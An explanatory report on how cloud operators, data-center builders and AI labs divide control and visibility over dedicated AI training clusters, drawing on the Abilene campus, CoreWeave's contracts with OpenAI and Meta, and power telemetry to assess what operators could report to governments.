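# What cluster operators and AI labs each control and can see on dedicated AI clusters

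## The companies and technical layers behind a dedicated AI cluster

A dedicated AI cluster is a group of linked servers that serves a single customer, an AI developer or "lab". Each server is called a node and usually holds several AI chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. They do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, and training or running a large AI model consists mostly of such arithmetic. The company that runs the hardware for the lab is called the operator, and it may or may not own the chips or the building.

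Companies that divide the work this way also know different things about what happens in the cluster. An operator can read the electricity meter and count the working servers, while the lab's engineers know which model they are training and on what data. Governments that want to monitor AI training therefore need to know how much an operator could tell them without the lab's help.

### Who does what at Abilene

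OpenAI trains models at an eight-building campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of its Stargate construction program. OpenAI did not build the campus and does not own the chips there.

The developer is Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings on a site called the Lancium Clean Campus, with money from funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. The same partners are paying for the other six buildings, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Crusoe. Accounts differ slightly on who leases the campus. Crusoe's announcement mentioned a single long-term tenant, a "Fortune 100 hyperscale" company, which fits Oracle but not OpenAI. Converge Digest's *Crusoe nears 5 GW of contracted AI infrastructure capacity* also describes the campus as purpose-built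 for Oracle (and mentions a separate Crusoe campus in Abilene, for Microsoft). McNevin's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* names both Oracle and OpenAI as tenants.

Oracle owns the chips, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers. Crusoe (2025) reported that Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems in June 2025 and that the first phase was running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, Oracle's cloud service, by the end of September. So Crusoe runs the buildings, Oracle runs the computers and OpenAI uses them. Oracle is therefore the operator in the sense defined above.

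As of November 1, 2026, Epoch AI puts the campus at 824 megawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment alone. It estimates the capital cost at $31.2 billion and the chips' combined capacity at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an older chip, so the total differs from the number of chips installed. Epoch AI rates the first building at 127,000 H100-equivalents, for example, but estimates that it holds about 50,000 GB200s.

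These figures are estimates based on satellite and drone images, regulatory filings, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment, and some parts are better supported than others. Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said on a September 10, 2026 earnings call that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to the customer, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. The remaining quarter of the total depends on a guess about when Buildings 7 and 8 opened. Epoch AI assumes they opened around the start of November, because in March Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had looked seven months before it opened.

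OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that the company trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, on Oracle's cloud and GB200 systems. Magouyrk said the same of the later GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the Astra training run was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs. Magouyrk's statement does not prove that operators can see which models their customers train, since Oracle may have heard it from OpenAI.

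### The layers, from the power line up

Each company controls some of the layers that make up a cluster. From the bottom:

1. Power and cooling. Substations, cables and generators supply the racks with electricity, and pumps and chillers carry the heat away. At Abilene, according to Oracle (2025), most of the power comes from the Texas grid, gas turbines will ultimately serve as backup, and the cooling liquid circulates in a closed loop.
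2. Servers and chips. A node combines ordinary processors, memory and several AI chips, and the AI chips do nearly all of the arithmetic. Fast links inside the node let its chips exchange data without going through the wider network.
3. Firmware. This is low-level software, stored in the devices themselves, that starts them and controls their hardware. Keeping it patched is normally the operator's duty, according to Heim, Fist and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of the part that cloud companies could play in AI regulation.
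4. Fabric. The fabric is the high-speed network that joins the chips of different nodes, so that thousands of them can work on one model. Crusoe's design for Abilene allows for hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single fabric across all eight buildings.
5. Operating system. The operating system of each node manages its memory, starts programs and gives them access to the chips. Cloud companies often put a virtualization layer underneath, which splits one physical server into several virtual ones, but they also rent out "bare metal": servers without that layer, on which the customer installs and runs all the software.
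6. Scheduler. The scheduler assigns jobs to nodes and records when each job starts and stops. It also keeps a queue of jobs for which there are not yet enough free nodes.
7. Training code. This program defines the model, reads the data and sends the calculations to the chips. In it the lab's engineers set the size of the model, the choice of data and the length of the run.

On an operator-managed cluster, the operator runs the hardware and at least one of the operating system and the scheduler. On a lab-managed cluster, the lab runs everything from the operating system upward. The division between the two companies does not follow the layers exactly, because the cloud company keeps control of its network even with bare metal, as Heim and colleagues point out. OpenAI has said that Abilene "operates on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure", but this could describe either kind of cluster, because a cloud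 service can include bare metal.

### One training job, from submission to finish

Labs publish little about how training runs go from day to day, but *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, analyzes one. It covers the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), between August and December 2025. The cluster was much smaller than Abilene, with 63 nodes of eight Nvidia B200 chips each, or 504 chips in all. SK Telecom ran the cloud, Lablup supplied the scheduler, and the lab, Upstage, developed the model. Nvidia and the storage company VAST Data looked after their own equipment.

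A job begins when an engineer submits a program and requests a number of nodes to run it on. For Solar Open, the request was for 60 nodes, with three in reserve. The scheduler allocates all 60 at once or leaves the request in the queue, because a job with only some of its nodes would hang at the start while its chips waited for the missing nodes.

Once the nodes are free, the scheduler starts the training program on each of them. The program loads its data and the latest checkpoint from storage. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and everything else the program needs to continue. On this cluster, loading took about 25 minutes, at up to 230 gigabytes a second, and left roughly 200 gigabytes in each node's memory. After that, the storage network carried almost no traffic and the chips stayed more than 99% busy, except for a short dip about every two hours and 13 minutes, when the program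 saved a new checkpoint. Each node wrote about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint, or about 1.2 terabytes across all 60 nodes.

Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days. Because all the nodes work in step, one faulty chip can stop the entire job. The scheduler then replaces the bad node with a spare and restarts the job from the last checkpoint, losing any work done since. Reloading alone took a median of 31 minutes, and the new attempt could fail too. Only four of 12 chains of automatic retries ended in a running job. Larger clusters fail more often. Lablup cites an estimate by Erben and colleagues that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, about the scale of the Astra run, would have a failure roughly every half hour.

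Identifying training runs from a scheduler's records requires someone who knows the project, because the scheduler counts jobs but doesn't record which ones belong together. Lablup's logs, for example, contain 224 multi-node sessions from 73 days of work on essentially one model.

The run finishes when the training code has processed all its planned data. Solar Open's training had a main phase on passages of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then two shorter phases on passages of 32,000 and 100,000 tokens. The last checkpoint holds the trained model. The program then exits, and the scheduler records the time and frees the nodes.

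In one episode from the campaign, each company could see only part of the problem. When Upstage first scaled up to 60 nodes, starting a job took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. The training program's logs showed only a delay, and the storage system's measurements didn't show which read pattern was causing it. The companies found the cause only after they put all their measurements on one timeline. The nodes were making many small, scattered reads instead of the long, continuous ones the engineers had intended. Fixes on both sides cut the start time to under eight minutes. Lablup concludes that no single team could have found the cause. It sells software of this kind, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its account of what each company was missing is specific enough to take seriously.

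### Inside a training step

Between two checkpoints the program repeats one short cycle, the training step. In the forward pass, the model receives a batch of text and predicts, at each position, which token comes next. The program compares the predictions with the real text and computes a single number, the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad. In the backward pass it works back through the model and calculates, for every parameter, how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. These values together are the gradient. Last comes the optimizer update, which moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

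new θ = old θ − η × g

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the step size, a small number that the engineers choose. Common optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients, which is one reason a checkpoint is larger than the model.

In the main phase of Solar Open's training, each of the 480 working GPUs processed 28 passages per step, for a total of 13,440 passages and about 55 million tokens. Because each GPU processed different text, each computed a different gradient, and the GPUs had to average their results over the fabric before the update. This is why one slow node delays all the others, and why training alternates regularly between calculation and communication.

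The cycle repeats many times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives the size of the model's text data only as more than 10 trillion tokens. One pass through 10 trillion tokens would take about 180,000 steps at Solar Open's batch size, though OpenAI's batch size may well differ.

Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass. The parameters stay fixed, so there are no gradients to average and no optimizer. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and user requests arrive unevenly over the day. Each copy of the model occupies a limited group of chips, and many copies can run side by side without waiting for one another. Heim and colleagues therefore expect a steady load on the chips during training, with little traffic to the outside world, and a variable load during inference. Reinforcement learning, a common later stage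 of training, combines the two. The model first generates answers, as in inference, and the program then updates the parameters according to how good they were. A dedicated cluster can also be used for both training and inference, as Crusoe reported at Abilene within months of the first racks arriving.

### Why a government might ask the operator

Heim and colleagues argue that governments now depend largely on what labs choose to report about themselves, and that labs have growing reasons to obscure that information. The operator, which rents the chips to the lab, already keeps records for billing and repairs, and a customer can hardly falsify how many chips it rented or for how long. Few companies can supply computing on this scale, and each typically serves several AI developers, so a government would have only a few firms to deal with. Heim and colleagues compare the operator's role to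 that of banks, which must verify their customers' identities and keep records to help stop illicit payments.

They also see two limits. Operators cannot normally inspect a customer's code or data. And when a lab runs its own data centers, the operator and the lab are the same company, so there is no second source in the very case where a government might want one.

The physical side of the Abilene cluster belongs to two firms, whereas Heim and colleagues have in mind a single company that owns and operates data centers. Crusoe runs the buildings, with their power and cooling, and Oracle has the chips and the cloud service. A government that wanted to check the electricity use against the number of chips might therefore have to ask both.

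## Control, observation and permission in contracts between operators and labs

An operator may be able to stop a training run without knowing what the run is for. It may also be able to record information that it has promised its customer not to record. What it could tell a government therefore depends on its contract as well as its equipment, so it helps to distinguish control, observation and permission.

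Control of something means being able to change or stop it. Observation means being able to measure it. Permission means being allowed to collect, keep or disclose the measurement. An operator can have one of these permissions without the others. For example, a technician who reads an error code off a server during a repair has collected a measurement, but may have no right to store it or show it to anyone outside the company.

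An operator that can cut the power but cannot see the jobs has control without observation. Cutting the power stops every job at once, and each job loses the work done since its last checkpoint. The operator couldn't stop only the job that broke a rule, because it wouldn't know which nodes were running it.

An inspector with a meter on the power cables can measure the load but can't change anything. The inspector still needs the owner's permission or a legal right to enter the building. Observation from farther away may not need any agreement. For example, Epoch AI can study the cooling equipment at Abilene on satellite images without a contract with Oracle.

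An operator may have switches that can log how much data each node sends, but have promised the lab to leave logging off. The operator is then able to observe this traffic but lacks permission to do so. A government could remove that obstacle with a statute, which would normally prevail over a private contract. However, the statute would only help from then on, because there would be no logs from before it took effect.

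Contracts can also restrict the use of control. For example, the operator may be able to switch off the cluster but have agreed to do so only in a few listed cases.

### What CoreWeave sells to OpenAI

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing for AI, has filed two of its customer contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with some passages blacked out. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, subtitled "Bare Metal Environment", took effect on May 8, 2025. The agreement sets the general terms, and separate order forms specify what OpenAI rents. It does not govern Abilene, where Oracle is the operator.

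Section 1(p) defines the service as bare metal infrastructure, so by default this is a contract for what the previous section called a lab-managed cluster, though an order form could add other services. The definitions divide the cluster into two parts. The "CoreWeave Systems" are the equipment and infrastructure that CoreWeave uses to provide the service. The "Customer Environment" is whatever OpenAI deploys or manages on top, and OpenAI alone is responsible for it.

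Any file that someone uploads, creates, changes or stores in the Customer Environment counts as "Processed Customer Data". This definition matters for reporting because it covers the training code, training data and checkpoints. It also covers the scheduler's records if OpenAI runs the scheduler inside its own environment.

CoreWeave is responsible for repairs. Under section 2(c), it maintains the service and provides "smarthands" support, in which technicians in the data center do physical work on the machines for a remote customer. The two companies must agree on a ticketing process and on how quickly CoreWeave must respond when a server or network equipment breaks. CoreWeave should therefore have a dated record of many hardware faults without having to look at the customer's computing jobs.

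CoreWeave has less freedom to alter the equipment. Under section 2(b), it needs OpenAI's written consent before it changes any "Technical Specification", a term that the order forms define. It may replace a part with an identical or similar one if the swap causes no delay and does not harm performance, security or availability. If a government asked CoreWeave to fit a new measuring device to every server, it would need OpenAI's written consent for any device that changed a specification. A device that slowed the servers or opened a new way into them would also be unlikely to qualify as an identical or similar replacement.

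The same section also lets OpenAI ask for new features, which CoreWeave must provide at cost plus a margin unless this is impracticable. Under a term like this, a lab could order an outside record of its computing.

### When CoreWeave may stop the service

CoreWeave holds the physical means to shut the cluster down, but section 2(d) leaves it few occasions to use them. CoreWeave may suspend the service

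- when a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it,
- when a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand,
- for outages that both companies have planned,
- because of events outside its control, such as natural disasters, and
- under section 11(a), when OpenAI has not paid undisputed bills.

OpenAI can also request a suspension under the security standards. Even critical maintenance requires at least 24 hours' notice.

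After suspending the service, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI why, as far as the law allows, and do its best to restart the service as soon as possible. If the reason is a law enforcement order or an injunction, CoreWeave must also cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests to challenge the order. OpenAI doesn't pay for the lost service unless the suspension followed a legal demand that resulted solely from OpenAI's breach of the agreement.

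The list doesn't include unlawful use by the customer, and section 9(c) shows that the omission is deliberate. If OpenAI or its users break the law with the service, or violate CoreWeave's acceptable use policy, CoreWeave's sole remedy is indemnification, which means OpenAI has to cover the costs when third parties bring claims against CoreWeave. CoreWeave may not terminate the agreement because of such use, so the cluster keeps running. CoreWeave has redacted the list of claims that OpenAI must cover, but the liability clause mentions unlawful use among them and exempts it from the general cap on damages. OpenAI could therefore owe a very large sum.

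If a future law prohibited some kind of training run and CoreWeave's staff learned that OpenAI had started one, CoreWeave could not switch off the cluster on its own initiative or end the contract for that reason. It would have to wait for a court or a regulator. On the plain reading, CoreWeave has control of the cluster but has given up the right to use that control to enforce the law itself. Section 9(c) does preserve the parties' other rights to terminate, for instance after a material breach that the other side fails to repair, so lawyers might argue for termination if the same conduct also broke another promise in the contract.

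### What CoreWeave may look at and keep

Section 4(a) is the main protection for the lab's work. CoreWeave may not access, intercept, use, share or disclose Processed Customer Data except as far as necessary to comply with the law or a binding demand from the authorities. Before it does so, it must take legal advice and notify OpenAI in writing. It must also give OpenAI reasonable help in seeking a protective order, a court order limiting who may see the material. Because the ban covers interception, it applies to data moving between machines as well as stored files.

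CoreWeave needs some rights over OpenAI's data because storing a file legally counts as copying it. Under section 4(d), OpenAI keeps ownership and licenses CoreWeave to host, store and transfer the data solely to provide the service. CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to assess the data for information subject to particular legal requirements. Cloud companies have a reason to disclaim the obligation, since they don't want to be liable for what their customers store. The words "or right" mean that CoreWeave also has no right to scan OpenAI's training data for, say, files subject to export controls.

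Section 4(f) requires CoreWeave to apply a zero retention policy to Processed Customer Data, subject to applicable law. The details are in an exhibit that is not public. Under this policy, a government that asked the operator for a lab's files after the fact should expect to find none. The policy need not cover repair tickets or power readings, which CoreWeave produces itself.

The most important clause for monitoring is section 4(i), on "Aggregated Statistics". These include statistical data, performance information and metadata from CoreWeave's instruments and logs about the operation of the service. CoreWeave may collect them only if they relate to how it performs its own obligations. The clause's examples are uptime, availability, response times, service performance, error rates, capacity utilization, security events and the speed of support. The statistics also must not contain customer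 data or confidential information, and must not be enough for anyone to discover either.

CoreWeave is allowed to record capacity utilization, but the published agreement doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a government could use the figure to estimate how much computing a lab has done. It could mean the share of rented nodes that are working and available, which measures CoreWeave's performance. It could also mean how busy the chips in those nodes are, which mostly measures OpenAI's behavior and is harder to justify as a record of whether CoreWeave has kept its promises.

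Whether a statistic is permitted might also depend on its level of detail, even when it comes from the same instrument. A monthly average of utilization would hide the short dips that occur when a training program saves a checkpoint. A log with a reading every few seconds could show those dips, how often the lab saves its model, and when a run stops and restarts. OpenAI could reasonably call that information confidential.

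The second condition also depends on what a skilled analyst can infer, which changes over time. If researchers found a way to estimate a model's size from power readings, a log that was harmless when the parties signed the contract might become enough to reveal a secret. CoreWeave would then have reason to stop collecting it or to record it less precisely.

Section 3(c) also bars CoreWeave from reverse engineering the Customer Environment or otherwise trying to derive its source code or "underlying algorithms". Lawyers wrote this kind of clause for software, but it might also cover an attempt to work out a lab's training method from patterns in its power use. It is less likely to cover a rough judgment that a cluster was probably training a model rather than serving users. Section 4(g) requires CoreWeave to monitor its own systems for break-ins and other suspicious activity. This gives it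 a legitimate reason to keep fairly detailed security logs, but not to use them to study OpenAI's training runs.

### What CoreWeave may tell others

Permission to collect a figure doesn't allow a company to publish it. Section 6(a) covers confidential information that one company gives the other, or that a company obtains through "inspection or observation", if a reasonable person would understand it to be confidential. A lab's utilization figures would very likely qualify. The existence of the agreement and the terms of the order forms are also confidential. The order forms probably state the number and type of chips that OpenAI has reserved, in which case those details are confidential too.

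Under section 13(a), CoreWeave may disclose OpenAI's identity and the nature of the agreement to the institutional lenders that finance the service, if it notifies OpenAI first and the lenders are bound to confidentiality. There is no similar exception for voluntary disclosure to a government. CoreWeave could not easily hire an outside firm to do the monitoring either, because it needs OpenAI's approval for subcontractors that handle a core part of the service, and the firm would have to keep the same information confidential.

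The cap on liability in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does not apply to breaches of confidentiality, although companies that commit such breaches in commercial contracts often face only limited damages. If CoreWeave's managers volunteered a figure about OpenAI's training to a regulator and a court later found that they had no right to, the contract would not limit the damages OpenAI could claim.

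Under section 6(d), CoreWeave may disclose confidential information if a court or another competent governmental body orders it to, or if a law or regulation requires it. It must first make commercially reasonable efforts to warn OpenAI, if the law allows, so that OpenAI can challenge the disclosure. It then hands over only the part its lawyers consider legally required, and asks the authorities to treat it as confidential.

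Under the section's special rule for securities filings, CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file the terms of the agreement, but OpenAI could not unreasonably withhold it. The text is public because investors in a listed company have a claim to know about its largest contracts, so an unlisted operator might never have had to publish anything.

### What the public text leaves out

The published agreement has 17 pages and a list of exhibits, but the exhibits themselves are missing. They are the service levels, the acceptable use policy, two agreements on personal and health data, the maintenance policy and the security standards. Several of these probably state in more detail what CoreWeave measures. A service level agreement, for example, has to define uptime in a way that both companies can check.

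The missing documents could also override the published ones. Under section 13(e), the order form prevails over all other documents in a conflict, and the exhibits prevail over the body of the agreement. An order form could therefore let CoreWeave collect more or less than section 4(i) does. CoreWeave has also blacked out parts of relevant sections, including a sentence at the end of the clause on technical specifications and some words in the ban on reverse engineering.

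The agreement also may not cover all the computing that OpenAI rents from CoreWeave. A credit agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, a website that indexes company filings, refers to a master services agreement between the same two companies dated March 7, 2025, two months before this one. Some of the capacity may fall under that earlier agreement, and its terms could differ.

### The agreement with Meta

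The second contract is with Meta, which owns Facebook and also develops AI models. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta was signed on December 8 and 10, 2023, and took effect on the later date. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) confirms the December 10 date and gives September 30, 2025, as the date the company filed the text. The agreement is about 17 months older than the first contract, although its filing date can make it look newer.

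The agreement is still in use. Meta placed a new order under it on March 31, 2026. Through that order and an option on an earlier one, Meta committed to pay about $21 billion for computing that runs into 2032.

Like the OpenAI contract, the Meta agreement covers infrastructure, but section 1(s) also includes "platform-as-a-service" and "container-as-a-service", in which the operator runs part of the software. (A container packages a program with everything it needs to run.) The agreement could therefore cover an operator-managed cluster. Whether Meta uses it that way depends on the order forms, which are not public.

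| Matter | CoreWeave–OpenAI, May 2025 | CoreWeave–Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Bare metal | Infrastructure, platform and container services |
| Changes to the service | Written consent for technical specifications | Reasonable efforts to give notice |
| Suspension without a legal demand | Planned outages, unpaid bills, events outside CoreWeave's control | Also emergency maintenance and the security of CoreWeave's systems, at its sole discretion |
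| Unlawful use | Indemnification, no right to terminate | A breach, with termination if it is material and Meta does not cure it |
| Statistics | On CoreWeave's own performance | Also on Meta's use of the service |
| Checking customer data for legal requirements | No obligation and no right | No obligation |
| Deletion of customer data | Zero retention policy | At Meta's request after the contract ends, following a recovery period |

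The contracts' wording shows the difference in the fourth row. Under section 3(a) of the Meta contract, any use that violates the acceptable use policy is a breach. The corresponding passage in the OpenAI contract lists the documents whose violation is a material breach, but the list does not include the acceptable use policy.

For a government, the clause on statistics matters most in practice. Under section 6(c), CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics on it. CoreWeave owns these statistics and may use them for any internal business purpose, or in any way the law permits, as long as they contain no customer data and do not identify Meta, its users or its confidential information. That arguably allows CoreWeave to give a regulator anonymous usage figures without asking Meta. But few customers commit $21 billion, so an official who saw the figures for one very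 large cluster could probably guess whose it was, and Meta's lawyers could then argue that the figures identified their client.

Section 3(d) appears broader still. It lets CoreWeave access information and disclose it to a government body for four purposes: complying with a court order or subpoena, investigating credible security risks to CoreWeave's systems, dealing with "fraud, security or technical issues", and answering support requests from Meta's users. Only the first presupposes a legal demand. The last makes little sense as a reason to disclose information to a government, so the drafters probably combined two rights, one to access information for support and security and another to disclose it to the authorities.

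Even on a generous reading, section 3(d) gives CoreWeave a right to report hackers or fraud, and a large training run by a paying customer is not a security problem for CoreWeave's network. Other clauses restrict disclosure, so a careful lawyer would not rely on section 3(d) alone. Section 4(d) bars CoreWeave from accessing or sharing Meta's data except to provide the service or as the law requires. Section 5(b)(iii), which deals with security breaches, requires CoreWeave to get Meta's written approval before it makes a statement to any third party, including regulators, about an incident or about "Customer Information", unless data protection rules require the statement. The contract defines "Customer Information" as practically everything CoreWeave learns in connection with the agreement, apart from Meta's own files.

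The two contracts have nearly the same terms on compelled disclosure. CoreWeave may disclose Meta's confidential information when a court, a government body or a law requires it, but must first make reasonable efforts to warn Meta. The cap on CoreWeave's liability does not apply if CoreWeave breaches the confidentiality section.

Two contracts are too few to show whether operators generally get broader rights when they manage more of the software. They plausibly would, since a company that runs a platform has to watch how customers use it in order to keep it working. But the two contracts also differ in date and customer. OpenAI may have bargained harder in 2025 than Meta did in 2023, or cared more about secrecy.

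### Whether these terms are typical

Both agreements come from one operator. Other operators have disclosed the price and schedule of similar deals, but little about monitoring.

According to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), Microsoft will pay Nebius, an AI cloud company, up to about $17.4 billion for dedicated computing at a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, and Nebius is delivering it in nine tranches. Microsoft owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. If Nebius delivers late or misses its uptime requirements, Microsoft can claim service credits or cancel individual tranches. Nebius (2025) described the contract's provisions on service levels, late delivery, warranties and liability as customary for this kind of agreement.

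Where payments depend on uptime, both companies need a record of which servers were available and when, so most operators probably keep one. The payment terms give no similar reason to record how heavily the customer uses the chips, since Microsoft pays the same regardless.

TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity* summarizes Microsoft's contract with IREN, another data center company, but the terms it gives don't cover what IREN may measure or disclose. They are a five-year length, about 200 megawatts of computing equipment across four data centers in Childress, Texas, and a 20% prepayment for each tranche.

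SpaceX can end its cloud agreements with the AI lab Anthropic more easily than CoreWeave can end its published contracts, which allow termination only for cause, such as a breach or insolvency. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a SpaceX filing about the May 2026 agreements. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, after a lower initial rate, for computing at SpaceX's Colossus data centers through May 2029, and either company can terminate on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX's managers came to distrust what Anthropic was doing, they could therefore end the agreements without proving anything. But a training run shorter than 90 days could finish before the notice expired.

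The limits on suspension and termination in the OpenAI agreement are therefore not universal. Whether its limit on statistics is common remains unknown.

### Voluntary reports and legal duties

Under the OpenAI agreement, the information that a government might want falls into groups that call for different legal tools.

CoreWeave can voluntarily report the total number of chips it operates, their total electricity use and the location of its data centers, because these are facts about its own business. It can also confirm what is already public, including that OpenAI is a customer, since section 6(c) exempts information that became generally known without a breach. It has less freedom to report totals for dedicated clusters. When a whole data center serves one lab, the total for the building is also the figure for that lab, so a regulator who knows who the tenant is would learn the lab's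 figure from the total.

With OpenAI's consent, CoreWeave could report far more. A government could ask the lab to release its operator from confidentiality for specified figures, such as the number of chips and their monthly utilization. This would require no new law and would give the government a second source to compare with the lab's own account. But the lab being checked would have to agree, and it could presumably attach conditions to its consent or withdraw it for later reports.

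Without consent, CoreWeave can disclose most facts about a particular customer only if it has a legal duty to. For some of these facts, a duty to disclose is enough to obtain them, because CoreWeave should have the records anyway: how many chips OpenAI reserved, when each batch entered service, how often servers failed, and how much of the capacity was available. Section 6(d) lets CoreWeave hand these over once a competent authority orders it to.

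Requiring CoreWeave to disclose information would not produce detailed logs of power or network traffic, or a judgment about whether a cluster was training a model. CoreWeave may not be allowed to collect the logs or do the analysis. A government would have to require CoreWeave in advance to collect and keep the data, and specify what to record and how often. Section 4(i) contains no express exception for such a requirement, but CoreWeave promises in section 7(b) to comply with all laws that apply to its services, and a statute would normally override a contractual limit on statistics anyway.

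Section 4(a) would allow CoreWeave to open the lab's own files if a law or a binding demand made this necessary. But CoreWeave could make little use of this permission if it had no technical means of reading the files, which may well be the case when the lab runs the operating system and holds the encryption keys.

The Meta agreement changes the first of these boundaries and leaves the others roughly unchanged. CoreWeave may already collect statistics on how Meta uses the service, so a duty to disclose would cover more information about Meta than about OpenAI. A report naming Meta would still need Meta's approval or a legal requirement.

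A regulatory demand for access to customer data must be legally binding and come from an agency with oversight authority over CoreWeave. A letter from an agency that studies AI but has no power over cloud companies would therefore not release CoreWeave from its promises to OpenAI. If legislators wanted operators to report to a new AI regulator, they would have to give that regulator authority over the operators as well as the labs.

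They would also have to decide whether the lab may know about a disclosure. CoreWeave must try to warn OpenAI before disclosing any confidential information, unless the law forbids the warning. For customer data, section 4(a) requires written notice beforehand and makes no exception. Such notice would do little harm to regular reports on chips and utilization, because the lab would expect them anyway. An unannounced check would work only if the law authorizing it also prohibited the operator from notifying the lab.

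## Power, cooling and hardware repair

AI chips need electricity, cooling and frequent repairs no matter who runs the software on them, so the companies that provide these services keep similar records on lab-managed and operator-managed clusters.

### From the grid connection to the rack

Electricity reaches a large data center through a substation, which lowers the voltage from the transmission line. According to Epoch AI, the Abilene campus has a 200-megawatt substation, large enough for the first two buildings, and a 1-gigawatt substation that looked complete in July 2026. The campus also has ten gas turbines. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build AI power plants* (Simon, 2026) includes a thermal image of one of them running in late March. Outsiders can use such an image to tell that a turbine is on, but not what it is powering.

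*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the power path at a 150-megawatt site where Meta runs about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Meta is both operator and lab there, so its engineers can measure things that an outside operator might have promised not to measure. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and three main switchboards feed each hall. Each main switchboard carries about 3 megawatts, which smaller switchboards and then power panels divide among the racks. A panel can supply up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for about four racks of 36 chips.

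Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. The law firm Torys (2026) notes that servers fail within minutes if the cooling stops. Because Abilene's cooling loop is closed, OpenAI expects it to use only about as much new water a year as four households. A water meter would therefore be almost no guide to how hard the chips are working. The electricity used by the chillers and pumps is a better guide, but it also depends on the weather. At Meta's site, cooling electricity rose in summer, at times above what the planners had allowed for.

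### Where the duties split

When one company runs the building and another runs the computers, the building company usually supplies power, cooling, physical security and a network connection, and its tenant controls the servers. The law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *Activating the Colo Model* (2026) describes this as the typical arrangement. The lease specifies details such as whether the tenant pays for metered power or a fixed amount, and what temperature and humidity the landlord must maintain.

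Either the landlord or the tenant may be responsible for maintenance. Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations* describes one arrangement in which the landlord maintains the structure, building systems and common areas, and the tenant maintains its own premises and equipment. Some tenants negotiate the right to replace the company that runs the facility. According to ALI CLE, a provider of legal education, the owner under the strictest leases may enter certain areas only in specified emergencies. A landlord under such a lease would struggle to inspect the servers for a government.

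CoreWeave, the operator in the contracts with OpenAI and Meta, is a tenant at some sites. Applied Digital's *Datacenter Lease* (2025) names CoreWeave as the tenant and an Applied Digital subsidiary as the landlord. At such a site, the lab is CoreWeave's customer and may have no contract with the landlord.

If Abilene follows the usual pattern, Crusoe has the readings from the substations, switchboards and chillers, and Oracle has those from the racks and servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) says that companies renting out data center space often have limited visibility into how individual racks and servers are used.

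Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faulty power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, which cites reporting by The Information. For each outage, Crusoe should have a record of the broken equipment, Oracle of the servers that went down, and OpenAI of the jobs that stopped. An official could compare the dates in these records without learning anything about the models.

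### What each meter shows

In-band telemetry consists of measurements that software reads on a server's main operating system. Out-of-band telemetry comes from outside that operating system, for example from a power meter. The difference matters most on a lab-managed cluster, where the operator needs the lab's cooperation for in-band readings but can read its own meters at any time.

The intervals in this table come from published examples, and other sites may differ.

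| Level | Interval | Who probably has the reading | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 5 to 15 minutes | Utility and building company | The size of the load and whether most of the site is running |
| Hall switchboards and panels | As short as 3 seconds | Building company | Which halls are busy, and when very large jobs start or stop |
| Rack | Every few seconds | Operator | Which racks are switched on and working |
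| Server and chip | 0.1 seconds | Whoever runs the operating system | The phases of a job, often including single training steps |

More detailed power readings aren't always more accurate. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstated consumption when compared with an oscilloscope, which records rapid changes in voltage and current, and with the sensors on the power panels. Meta now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's rack readings, the value that 70% do not exceed, because it comes closest to the panel sensors' readings. A regulator comparing a landlord's figures with an operator's should therefore expect some disagreement even if both are honest.

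Power readings can also differ because meters cover different equipment. A site's total includes cooling and other building equipment, and is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

Power readings make it easy to tell working servers from idle ones. Vercellino and colleagues, at a US government laboratory, tested nodes with four Nvidia H100 GPUs and two CPUs. The GPUs and CPUs in an idle node together drew about 420 watts, against a rated maximum of 3,520 watts. During training, average power rose in proportion to the number of nodes.

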